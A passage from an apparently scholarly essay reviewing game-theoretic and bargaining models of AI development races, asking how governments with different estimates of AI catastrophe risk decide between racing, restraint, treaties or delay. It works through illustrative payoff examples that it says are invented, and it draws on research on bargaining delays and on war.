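In published models, winning is uncertain and countries' choices affect each other. Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND extend their model to many rounds, in which countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until artificial general intelligence arrives. In that version, a country may stay cautious even where the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, if caution brings greater benefits in the meantime.

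How much better caution has to be than hurrying alone depends on how soon the country expects the final round. Suppose the net advantage of haste is 10. If the technology has a 1% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to yield only about 0.1 more per round. If the chance is 50%, caution has to yield 10 more. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore disagree about restraint because one expects the technology much sooner.

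Roussel and colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, add a gap in capability between a frontrunner and a laggard. Their formulas give the severity C at which each state would pause. Take two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then give these results for a 15% risk:

| Severity of catastrophe (winning safely = 1) | What the states do |
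|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

When one state is ahead in the race, the two may act differently even if they agree about the risk. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses at any severity C above about 1, even if the laggard races. The laggard races at any C below about 3.7, even if the leader pauses. At a C of 2, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, although both estimate the risk at 15%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

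Their condition also gives a threshold estimate if we hold the speed advantage of racing fixed and let the risk vary. For equal states, the threshold is about 0.39/(1 + C). With C at 9, the threshold is 3.9%, compared with 10% in the simplest model. It is lower because a state that pauses gives up less. It still has an even chance of winning later, and racing alone raises that chance only to 82%. Estimates of 20% and 1% still fall on opposite sides of the threshold for any severity C between about 1 and 38.

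*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace g, where 1 is a company's top speed in developing AI. Once the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and this risk never falls as the gap widens. A company's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. The paper summarises the danger of a race as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly as the race's changing risk.

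- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and no equilibrium of the kind the model focuses on has them keep pace with safety research forever from an equal start.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race instead of both pacing. The higher cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger. A long delay before rivals can see each other's progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

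Both companies in this model know the true hazard. But the proof for the lowest range shows that either company could gain by breaking away and racing forever, whatever its rival did, and that calculation uses only the company's own estimate of the hazard. If the two companies' estimates differed, one estimate below the lower cutoff would be enough to end permanent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

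*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models those two countries directly. In its starting game, each country sabotages the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse, but Root finds that existential risk that accumulates could make cooperation possible.

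None of these results covers two states with different estimates. Abraham and colleagues leave that case to future work, as do Roussel and colleagues, who treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact. Roussel and colleagues expect that the outcome would change if states held different beliefs about that harm, and that it would also depend on what each state knows of the other's beliefs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) avoids this case by assuming that its signatories regard AI as about as risky as nuclear war was in the 1960s and hold similar beliefs about AI's economic benefits. *Against racing to AGI* finds cooperation realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race.

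### An example with two different estimates

The following example extends RAND's table by giving each state its own estimate. Abraham and colleagues did not publish it, and its numbers are invented.

The state that comes first gets 100 and the other gets 40. If both race or both restrain themselves, each comes first half the time. A state that restrains itself while its rival races comes first 30% of the time. A catastrophe can happen only if at least one state races, and it reduces each state's payoff by 200. Mutual restraint delays benefits, which reduces each state's payoff by 5. The high-estimate state puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 20%, so it expects to lose 40 from catastrophe, while the low-estimate state puts it at 1% and expects to lose 2.

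A state that races alone, for example, comes first 70% of the time, for an average payoff of 82. After subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe, racing alone is worth 42 to the state with the high risk estimate and 80 to the state with the low one.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff at a 20% estimate | Payoff at a 1% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 65 | 65 |
| Races | Restrains | 42 | 80 |
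| Races | Races | 30 | 68 |
| Restrains | Races | 18 | 56 |

The high-estimate state does best by matching its rival. If the rival shows restraint, it gets 65 by doing the same and 42 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 30 by racing and 18 by showing restraint. The low-estimate state does better by racing in both cases, getting 80 instead of 65 if its rival shows restraint and 68 instead of 56 if its rival races. The high-estimate state can foresee this, so it races too and gets 30, less than half of what it would get from mutual restraint.

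A state's payoff is 82 minus 200 times its estimate of catastrophe risk if it races alone, and 65 if both states show restraint. These payoffs are equal at an estimate of 8.5%, which is the threshold in this example. At an estimate of 2.5%, a state is indifferent between mutual restraint and a race by both.

A state whose estimate is 5% falls between these lines. It would get 60 from a mutual race, 65 from mutual restraint and 72 from cheating, so it wants a treaty but would break one that nobody enforced. The state whose estimate is 1% falls below both lines. It prefers the mutual race by 68 to 65 and would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty unless a side payment covered the difference of 3.

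Changing the numbers would move the threshold, but only a large change would put both states on the same side of it. The loss from a catastrophe would have to exceed 1,700 before the low-estimate state preferred restraint, or fall below 85 before the high-estimate state preferred to race. Making the prize more equal would not be enough either. If the loser also got 100, the threshold would fall only to 2.5%, because restraint would still reduce a state's payoff by 5.

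The example assumes that mutual restraint removes all the danger, which favors restraint. If the high-estimate state thought restraint would only halve the risk, to 10%, mutual restraint would be worth 45 to it, barely more than the 42 from racing alone. If it thought restraint would cut the risk only to 12%, it would race. A government can therefore be very worried about AI and still reject a halt because it doesn't expect the halt to help much.

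Estimates of a pause's benefit depend partly on how long the dangerous phase of AI development would take at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause that both sides keep, and finds a 2.3% chance of catastrophe if that phase would take 18 months and a 10.3% chance if it would take 36 months.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

If its rival races, each state in the table gains 12 by racing too. The high-estimate state gets 30 instead of 18, and the low-estimate state gets 68 instead of 56. The estimates don't affect this gain because the danger is the same whether or not the state joins the race.

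*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a general argument on this effect. In the model, the leader is whoever deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The leader bears the cost of deployment and gets most or all of the value if the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, the leader and the follower suffer equally. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Tan concludes that the prospect of even a very large catastrophe would not deter a race.

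Suppose that deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 200, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets none of its value. A state would rather lead than follow if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the AI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each state hurries to deploy an AI that it expects to do harm. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower limit at 12.5.

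The algebra is right, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. If neither state deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 10. Tan acknowledges this. He contrasts RAND's model, which applies before a race has begun, with his own, which describes a race already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In the table above, the catastrophe estimate cancels out only if the rival is going to race anyway. If the rival restrains itself, the high-estimate state loses 23 by racing and the low-estimate state gains 15, a difference due entirely to their estimates.

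The cancellation also occurs only if a state's own restraint has no effect on the danger. RAND's model assumes this, because one hasty country is enough to cause the full harm. Suppose instead that the high-estimate state puts the risk at 20% if both race and 12% if only one does. Holding back alone would then be worth 34 to it, compared with 30 from a mutual race, so it would hold back even if its rival raced. In this example, it would do so whenever a second racer adds more than six percentage points to the risk. The low-estimate state would never hold back for this reason, because it puts the whole risk at 1%.

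Other models support partial cancellation at most. In the Leuven model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses and still wins has avoided a catastrophe. Gan finds that one company's restraint lowers the risk to the whole industry, though by much less than a rule that binds every company. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that, with an 18-month dangerous phase, a well-timed pause by the leader alone leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for the 36-month joint pause.

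Tan's argument therefore describes what happens after restraint fails better than it explains why restraint must fail. But it does show that once the state with the higher risk estimate is convinced its rival will race, more alarming evidence about AI gives it no reason to slow down unless slowing down would itself reduce the risk.

### When worry about catastrophe speeds up the race

Greater worry can even be a reason to go faster. Tan considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Such a state believes that coming first would also lower the chance of catastrophe. He calls the value of this reduction the saviour premium, which equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of succeeding at safety. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the most worried state may have the strongest reason to race.

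In the table's terms, suppose the high-estimate state puts the risk at 20% if it comes first and 30% if its rival does. Joining the race raises its chance of coming first from 30% to 50%, which cuts its estimate of the overall risk from 27% to 25%. This reduction is worth 4, so the gain from joining rises from 12 to 16. If each government believes it is the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, but both have this extra reason to hurry.

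Someone who shares the high-estimate state's fears might want to help it win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether such help would make disaster less likely. It uses one of the few AI race models in which the competitors hold different beliefs. Each competitor divides its computing power between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety. They disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides. Each knows exactly what the other believes and acts on its own belief.

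Which competitor it is better to subsidise depends on how much their beliefs differ. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one competitor thinks safety is almost free, giving cheap computing power to the more worried competitor, which thinks safety is expensive, does more good. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the less worried competitor can be safer. If any competitor can cause a disaster, even a very large disagreement doesn't guarantee that helping the more worried one is better.

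Jensen and colleagues find similar reversals when the competitors disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Subsidizing the more cautious competitor pushes the other to cut back on safety to keep up. Subsidizing the less cautious one gives it a comfortable lead, which lets it spend on safety, while its cautious rival still makes few cuts of its own.

These findings come from solving the model at many chosen settings, not from a proof. Nobody in the model can leave the race, so it can't show whether different beliefs would prevent a halt. It does show that a state with a high risk estimate can't assume that its lead makes everyone safer.

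### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

People can fail to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe even when they agree on the odds. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this in laboratory games about climate change, published as *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Volunteers played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could keep their tokens or contribute them to a common pool, and if the pool fell short of a tipping point, everyone in the group lost a large sum. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions, but neither was binding.

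In the basic game, everyone knew the tipping point, 150 tokens, and how much they would lose by missing it. In other versions, the size of the loss was uncertain, the tipping point could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, or both.

Groups that knew where the tipping point was usually contributed enough to avert the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the tipping point was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Players still agreed on ambitious targets but contributed too little to meet them.

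Barrett and Dannenberg explain the result with the same two games that appear in the AI debate. When the tipping point is known, players face a coordination game, because a player who expects the others to do their part knows that withholding a single contribution would ruin everyone. If the tipping point could be at any of 100 places, contributing one more token lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, so each player is tempted to keep it and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

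Their follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrower than a certain width, and almost never did when it was wider. Reducing uncertainty modestly might therefore achieve nothing if the range stays too wide.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. Two governments could both estimate a 20% risk of catastrophe from an unrestrained race and still each think one more model would probably be safe. This suggests that agreeing on where to stop helps more than agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible.

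The comparison has limits, partly because the players risked only small sums. Each player was also one of ten, whereas each of the two leading states has far more influence over the outcome, which should make cooperation easier. But Barrett and Dannenberg told all their players the same odds, and governments have no shared estimate to start from.

### How much is disagreement and how much is distrust

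Replacing the low-estimate state in the table with a second high-estimate state doesn't guarantee restraint. Both states now face a stag hunt. If the rival restrains itself, restraint yields 65 and racing yields 42. If the rival races, restraint yields 18 and racing yields 30. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is at least 34% likely to restrain itself.

The trust that a state needs depends on its estimate:

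| Catastrophe estimate | Would it want an enforceable treaty? | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to restrain itself without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | No chance is high enough |
| 5% | Yes | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | Yes | 80% |
| 20% | Yes | 34% |
| 50% | Yes | 13% |

Disagreement about catastrophe risk is therefore hard to separate from distrust. A state whose risk estimate is just above the threshold for wanting restraint has to be almost certain that its rival will comply, while a state with a much higher estimate can accept a large chance of betrayal. Evidence that raises both states' estimates from 10% to 20% would make a treaty much easier to keep, even though both already wanted one.

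Doubts about the rival's estimate have the same effect as doubts about its honesty. Suppose both states put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, but each thinks the other probably has a low estimate and will race. If each thinks the other is less than 34% likely to hold back, both race, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation that they disagree about the risk, although they actually agree.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related kind of doubt, in which each company is unsure whether its rival is rational. When the companies have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Slow or unreliable information about the rival is also dangerous, because a company that stops can't count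 on the other noticing in time to stop too.

Gan's model shows that rivalry can prevent restraint even when the parties agree that the risk is high. Three companies agree that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that they do it anyway, finishing the dangerous phase in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. These companies care about a commercial prize and their own survival, whereas a government might weigh the loss of its population more heavily.

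It may not be necessary either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a treaty that uses special chips to reveal violations. They value the situation under the treaty at 1, winning a race at U, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Cheating doesn't pay if:

U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1

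Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U and a 10% chance of catastrophe. With those values, a state keeps the treaty unless cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. Using this example's two estimates instead changes that limit only to 83% for the high-estimate state and 67% for the low-estimate state. If inspectors can catch violations quickly enough to keep a cheater's chances close to even, both states comply. Both would also join the treaty, since an even chance of winning 1.5 is worth less than a guaranteed 1.

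In this model, the gap between estimates of 20% and 1% affects the decision to join an evenly matched race only if winning is worth between about 2 and 2.5 times the situation under the treaty. The range is narrow because defeat is assumed to be as bad as extinction. When the low-estimate state accepts restraint, it does so because it fears its rival, and hardly because it fears AI. Aarne and Petrie recognise that equating defeat with extinction is unrealistic, since states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. But a government can find a race frightening without equating the two, as long as it values what it already has more than an even chance of dominance.

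The low-estimate state's reasons for refusing therefore matter more than the size of the gap between the estimates. If it would sign an enforceable treaty, distrust is the main obstacle, and the two governments can leave their disagreement about AI unresolved. If it would still refuse, as the state at 1% does in the table, the other side has to change that state's estimate or the terms. Asking the state may not settle which case applies, because a government that hopes for a side payment has a reason to say it would refuse.

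## Why parties with different beliefs delay agreement

In the earlier example with estimates of 20% and 1%, the low-estimate state loses 3 if an enforceable treaty replaces the race, and the high-estimate state gains 35. Any side payment between 3 and 35 from the high-estimate state to the low-estimate state would leave both better off than racing. Two governments in this position might still negotiate for years while the race continues, because each expects better terms later.

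Economists have studied such delays mainly in wage disputes and lawsuits. Their main models deal with beliefs about who will have more bargaining power later in the talks, not about a danger that threatens both sides, so the results apply to catastrophe risk only with extra assumptions.

### Taking turns to make offers

The standard model is alternating-offer bargaining, which the economists Ingolf Ståhl and Ariel Rubinstein developed. Two parties divide a dollar. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counter-offer. Each round of waiting shrinks the dollar, say by 10%.

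The responder accepts any offer worth at least as much as being the proposer one round later, so the proposer offers exactly that much. The proposer gets about 53 cents and the responder about 47, which is 90% of 53. Both can work this out in advance, so they agree in the first round and lose nothing to delay.

In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz models bargaining in which chance decides who makes each offer and the parties disagree about the odds. The right to make an offer represents bargaining power in general. Both sides know each other's beliefs, and neither has private information.

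Suppose two parties are splitting a dollar and can agree today or tomorrow. The dollar will be worth 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take all 70 cents, because the other side gets nothing if it refuses. If each party is certain that it will make that offer, each demands at least 70 cents today. No split of the dollar gives both that much, so they wait until tomorrow.

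### Why lasting disagreement can produce a quick deal

Many economists had used this reasoning to explain strikes and lawsuits. Yildiz showed that it depends on the talks being short. Suppose there are four dates instead of two. The dollar still loses 30% of its value each round, and each side is still certain that it will make every remaining offer. The result comes from working backwards:

1. At the last date, the proposer takes everything.
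2. One round earlier, each side expects to take everything next time, which is worth 70 cents to it. They can't agree.
3. At the second date, both foresee that failure now means waiting two more rounds, for something worth 49 cents. Two demands of 49 cents fit into a dollar, so the proposer offers 49 and keeps 51.
4. At the first date, each side expects to get those 51 cents in the next round, which is worth about 36 cents now. Two demands of 36 cents fit easily, so they agree at once.

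Each side is as overconfident as before, but its rival will now still be overconfident in the next round. Such a rival demands nearly half the dollar, so even the side that makes the offer can gain little by waiting. Yildiz proved more generally that the two sides agree immediately if both know they will stay optimistic for long enough and neither expects to learn anything along the way.

The theorem covers optimism about a share in a future deal. It doesn't cover optimism about racing, which, unlike a deal, doesn't need the rival's consent. If each government is sure it would win the race, the two can demand more in total than any treaty offers, as in Fearon's example of two countries that both expect to win a war. Yildiz gives a similar case in which two parties expect so much from walking away that they never agree, however long the talks last. The two states here would both gain from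 restraint with a side payment, so the question is whether they would agree on a payment promptly.

### Waiting to persuade

People who disagree usually expect to learn something. Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), showed that this expectation can delay agreement, though optimism alone does not. A party that believes it has the stronger bargaining position must also believe that events will probably show this, so it expects its rival to see the evidence and accept worse terms. The rival expects the opposite, so both may wait.

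In Yildiz's model, each side believes that a coin with an unknown bias decides who makes each offer, and it starts with a belief about that bias as if it had already seen some rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that each side starts as if it had watched ten rounds and made the offer in eight of them. Each then gives itself an 80% chance of making any future offer. These chances add up to 160%, and Yildiz measures optimism by the excess over 100%, which here is 60 percentage points.

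Both sides add the same new observation after each real round. The excess falls to 55 points after one round, 50 after two and 29 after eleven, whoever made the offers. Learning slows as each new round becomes a smaller part of what the parties have seen.

The parties settle when each sees the other learning too slowly to justify more waiting. If each round of waiting costs 1% of the dollar, parties in the model with these numbers reach a deal after eleven failed rounds, which waste about a tenth of the dollar. Both sides can calculate this date at the start, but they can't settle earlier because the terms will depend on what happens in the meantime, and each side expects that to favour itself.

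The parties settle while they still disagree about their bargaining power. At the settlement, the chances they give themselves still add up to 129%, and the excess over 100% would take 584 rounds to become negligible by Yildiz's definition. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) gives corrected limits for the settlement date, which falls roughly when the excess is shrinking each round by between one and two times the loss from a one-round delay.

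Parties with firmer beliefs agree sooner. If each side acts as if it had watched 100 rounds and 80 had gone its way, it still gives itself an 80% chance that the next one will too, but a few new rounds will hardly change its mind, so the two sides settle at once. Yildiz expects a party to gain from being firm, because its rival gives up trying to convince it. A government therefore has a reason to appear more closed-minded about AI risk than it is. When the parties don't know each other's beliefs, Yildiz expects such posturing to lengthen the delay.

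Patience, by contrast, lengthens the delay. In the ten-round example, reducing the loss from waiting from 1% to 0.1% per round extends the delay from eleven rounds to between 44 and 66. The parties still lose less in total, because they lose so little each round. Yildiz calculates that delay of this kind can waste about 17% of what the parties are dividing.

Some evidence from lawsuits fits the model. Yasutora Watanabe applied a version of it to Florida medical malpractice cases from 1985 to 1999. He estimated, as Yildiz reports, that plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 96% chance of winning in court, while defendants gave them a 30% chance. The true figure was about 50%. The model predicted an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, close to the actual 7.4. But Watanabe inferred the initial beliefs from how the cases went instead of asking the parties, so the close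 fit is weaker evidence than a survey of their beliefs would have been.

### What each state expects a warning sign to do

Parties form the same expectation when they disagree about catastrophe. Suppose both governments are waiting for the result of a test. Both agree that a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not.

If the sign appears, Bayes' rule moves the high-estimate state from 20% to 50% and the low-estimate state from 1% to 3.9%. If it does not appear, they fall to 5.9% and 0.25%. Each state knows how the other would react, but they disagree about how likely the sign is:

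- The high-estimate state gives it a 32% chance (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). It therefore expects the low-estimate state to end up, on average, at 0.32 × 3.9% + 0.68 × 0.25%, or about 1.4%.
- The low-estimate state gives it a 20.6% chance (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2). It expects the high-estimate state to end up, on average, at 0.206 × 50% + 0.794 × 5.9%, or about 15%.

Each party expects the evidence to move the other towards its own view. It does not expect its own estimate to change on average, because if it expected the evidence to raise that estimate, it should have raised it already.

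Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Information Validates the Prior*. When two parties have different priors, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's average estimate closer to its own prior. The theorem requires some technical conditions, which always hold when there are only two possibilities, such as a real danger or none.

In the table below, accuracy is both the chance that the sign appears if the danger is real and the chance that it does not appear if the danger is not real.

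| Accuracy of the sign | Where the 20% state expects the 1% state to end up | Where the 1% state expects the 20% state to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 1% | 20% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 95% | 4% | 6% |
| 99% | 10% | 2% |
| 100% (perfect) | 20% | 1% |

A perfect test would show both states whether the danger is real. The high-estimate state thinks there is a 20% chance that it is, so it sees a 20% chance that the test will completely convince its rival. The low-estimate state sees a 99% chance that the test will completely reassure its rival.

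These figures are averages. If the 80% sign appears, the gap widens from 19 to 46 percentage points, much as it did after the laboratory incident in the first section. The calculation also assumes that both states interpret the sign the same way, which they may not.

*How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) tested whether people reason like this. Its 603 participants judged factual claims, such as whether rhino horn consists of the same protein as hair. Some then predicted how people with other views would respond to a hint of known accuracy.

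When two people started with different views, the predictor expected a hint that was right 65% of the time to narrow the gap by about 12 percentage points, and one that was right 90% of the time to narrow it by about 17. People therefore expected evidence to favour their own side, but they gave its quality much less weight than Bayes' rule requires. On politically sensitive claims, they expected the better hint to narrow the gap no more than the worse one. If officials think this way, they may hope events will persuade their rivals but see little value in waiting for a better test.

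### When persuading the other side pays

In Yildiz's model, the parties disagree about who is stronger, so persuading a rival always improves a party's terms. The payoffs from the previous section give one case where persuading a rival about catastrophe risk doesn't improve a party's terms.

Suppose the two states would settle on a side payment halfway between the least the low-estimate state would accept and the most the high-estimate state would pay. That payment would be 19 today. It would rise to about 46 if the warning sign appeared, because the high-estimate state would then be willing to pay much more for a treaty, and fall to about 6 if it did not. Given the probability each state assigns to the sign appearing, the high-estimate state expects to pay 18.6 on average if they wait, while the low-estimate state expects to receive only 14.

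Any payment between 14 and 18.6 is therefore better for both states than waiting, even if the delay itself harms neither. The low-estimate state expects the evidence to reassure its rival and reduce what the rival would pay, so it should sell its restraint now.

The opposite happens if they bargain over how strict the treaty should be. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, each state wants a level equal to its own estimate in percent, and they would settle halfway. Today they would settle at 10.5, the average of 20 and 1. The high-estimate state expects the test to raise the other's estimate to 1.4 on average, which would move the settlement to 10.7. The low-estimate state expects the test to lower the other's estimate to 15 on average, which would move it to 8. If waiting does them little harm, the high-estimate state won't accept less than 10.7 and the low-estimate state won't accept more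 than 8, so they wait for the test.

Both cases are simplified illustrations, but they suggest that governments that disagree about AI risk have more reason to delay when they are arguing over how tight a cap on AI development should be than when one is paying the other to accept a fixed cap.

### When waiting is itself dangerous

In the lawsuit models, delay costs the parties money. Delay in reaching an AI treaty could lead to a catastrophe, and the two governments disagree about how likely that is.

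Yildiz's 2003 paper includes a model close to this case. After each rejected offer, the talks may break down and leave both sides with nothing, and each side has its own fixed estimate of the chance of a breakdown. Yildiz proved that this disagreement causes no delay, however large it is. Neither side can gain by waiting to see who was right, because the only event that would prove the more worried side right also ends the talks.

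Disagreement about the risk affects the terms of a deal. Suppose the high-estimate state thinks each round of talks carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the low-estimate state thinks 1%, and each is equally likely to make the offer in any round. They agree immediately, and on average the high-estimate state gets about 5% of the gain from the deal while the low-estimate state gets about 95%. The shares are in a ratio of 1 to 20 because the high-estimate state thinks delay is twenty times as dangerous as the other state does. This result assumes that a deal removes the danger at once.

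The model of waiting to persuade becomes relevant again if evidence can arrive before a catastrophe. A danger that both sides recognise would then shorten the delay, because it works like impatience. In the ten-round example, adding a 5% risk of catastrophe per round removes the eleven-round delay.

But that model assumes both sides lose equally by waiting, and two governments with different estimates of the risk would expect different losses. The low-estimate state sees little danger in waiting for evidence that it expects to reassure its rival. The high-estimate state also expects the evidence to help its case, but it fears that a catastrophe may come first. It would probably accept a weaker treaty to get one sooner, though none of these models combines different beliefs with unequal losses from waiting.

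A growing danger can also make a treaty more valuable, which may encourage delay. *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Ortner, 2012) studies parties who divide something that may grow in value. Suppose a deal is worth 84 now and has an even chance each round of rising permanently to 100, but the parties value a deal 10% less for each round they wait. A sole owner would take the 84, but two parties who each expect to make the next offer would wait, because each hopes to take the larger share of the 100. Ortner found that this wasteful delay disappears when the parties can make offers very frequently.

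### Deadlines and elections

A fixed deadline can bring back the delay that long talks remove. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) explains why parties so often settle at the last minute. Parties that don't agree by the deadline get nothing, so whoever is stronger at that point can gain a lot. Suppose two sides are splitting a dollar, each expects to hold three quarters of the bargaining power at the deadline, and a dollar then is worth 80 cents now. Each side expects waiting to be worth 60 cents, so it won't accept less today. Together they want $1.20 from a single dollar, so they can't agree any earlier.

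An election can have the same effect, because it may change which side is stronger for years. Simsek and Yildiz cite a finding by the political scientist David Mayhew that, between 1947 and 1990, the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Talks on AI restraint could stall for the same reason before an election, or before the arrival of a new generation of chips that each government expects will put it ahead.

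The point after which people can no longer control AI is also a deadline, but nobody knows its date, and that uncertainty weakens the last-minute effect. Simsek and Yildiz find that the delay disappears if bargaining power also shifts quickly from one side to the other. They model an uncertain deadline as an extra reason for impatience and assume that both sides judge its timing in the same way, but two governments that disagree about catastrophe would judge it differently.

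*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) is closer to the AI case because its parties disagree about an outside fact, how a judge will rule. Public information about the case may arrive before the trial, and the parties settle as soon as it does. If it hasn't arrived, they may settle immediately, at some date before the trial, at the last moment or never, depending on how optimistic they are. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a trial leaves both sides able to pay what the judge orders.

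### More than two parties

An AI treaty may need the consent of several governments. Ali (2006) found in *Waiting to settle* that the immediate-agreement theorem can fail with three or more parties, even in very long talks.

In one of his examples, three parties divide a dollar that keeps 57% of its value each round, and each is sure that it will make every offer. In the first of five rounds, each party thinks waiting is worth 34 cents, so it won't accept less. A proposer who gave each of the others 34 cents would keep only 32, so the parties wait a round.

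In longer talks, moments when a deal is possible alternate with stalemates. Each party waits for the next good moment because it expects to be the one making the offer then. This kind of delay requires extreme optimism. With three patient and equally confident parties, each must believe it has more than about a two-thirds chance of making the next offer. If the parties are only moderately optimistic and the talks are allowed to run long enough, they still agree immediately.

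Ali also finds that majority voting can waste less than requiring everyone's consent. This helps little with a treaty, since a majority of governments can't usually bind the rest. But the delay he describes almost vanishes when offers are frequent, so it would matter more for talks held only at annual summits than for continuous negotiations.

### Betting instead of waiting

All these delays depend on the parties being unable to tie their shares to who turns out to be right. Yildiz removed that restriction in *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (2002). If the parties can sign contracts that cover every event they disagree about, immediate agreement is always a possible outcome, and under fairly mild conditions it is the only one.

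In the argument over strictness, states that waited for the test would settle at a strictness of about 27 if the warning sign appeared and about 3 if it did not. They could instead sign a treaty today with those same terms. The high-estimate state would still expect an average strictness of 10.7 and the low-estimate state an average of 8, but they would avoid the losses and danger of waiting. This works only if the terms depend on something both governments can observe and survive, such as a test result, and not on the catastrophe itself.

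## When disagreement about risk leads to threats or force

A state that can't get its rival to accept restraint may try to stop the rival's AI project with threats, sabotage or an attack. Political scientists have long studied how disagreement leads to war, but they have mostly studied disagreement about who would win, which works differently from disagreement about whether a project could kill everyone.

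### When both sides expect to win

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. A expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share of the prize lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of the war.

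Now suppose that B has its own estimate, r, of its chance of winning. A demands at least p − a and B demands at least r − b, so a deal is possible only if:

p + r ≤ 1 + a + b

In Fearon's earlier example, each side loses the equivalent of a fifth of the prize by fighting, so their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to 140% before the range of acceptable deals disappears. Two governments that each feel 65% sure of winning can still find a deal, but two that each feel 75% sure cannot. Smaller losses from fighting leave less room for disagreement. If each side would lose only 2% of the prize in an attack, 53% confidence on both sides is enough to rule out a deal. This is a reason to worry about covert sabotage, which involves far smaller losses than open war.

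The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete because rational leaders who disagree could compare information and find a deal, so he asks what stops them from doing so.

### Can rational states both stay optimistic?

Parties may disagree because they have different priors. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) modelled two nations that can bargain while they fight and that start with different priors about who would win a war fought to the finish. In their model, a later dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, presumably because a long war leaves less to disagree about.

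Fey and Ramsay objected that this explains very little. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is much like saying they fight because they like to. A theorist who assumes a common prior must explain both why beliefs diverged and why they later converged. Smith and Stam replied in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006) that different priors are a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle a disagreement by fighting.

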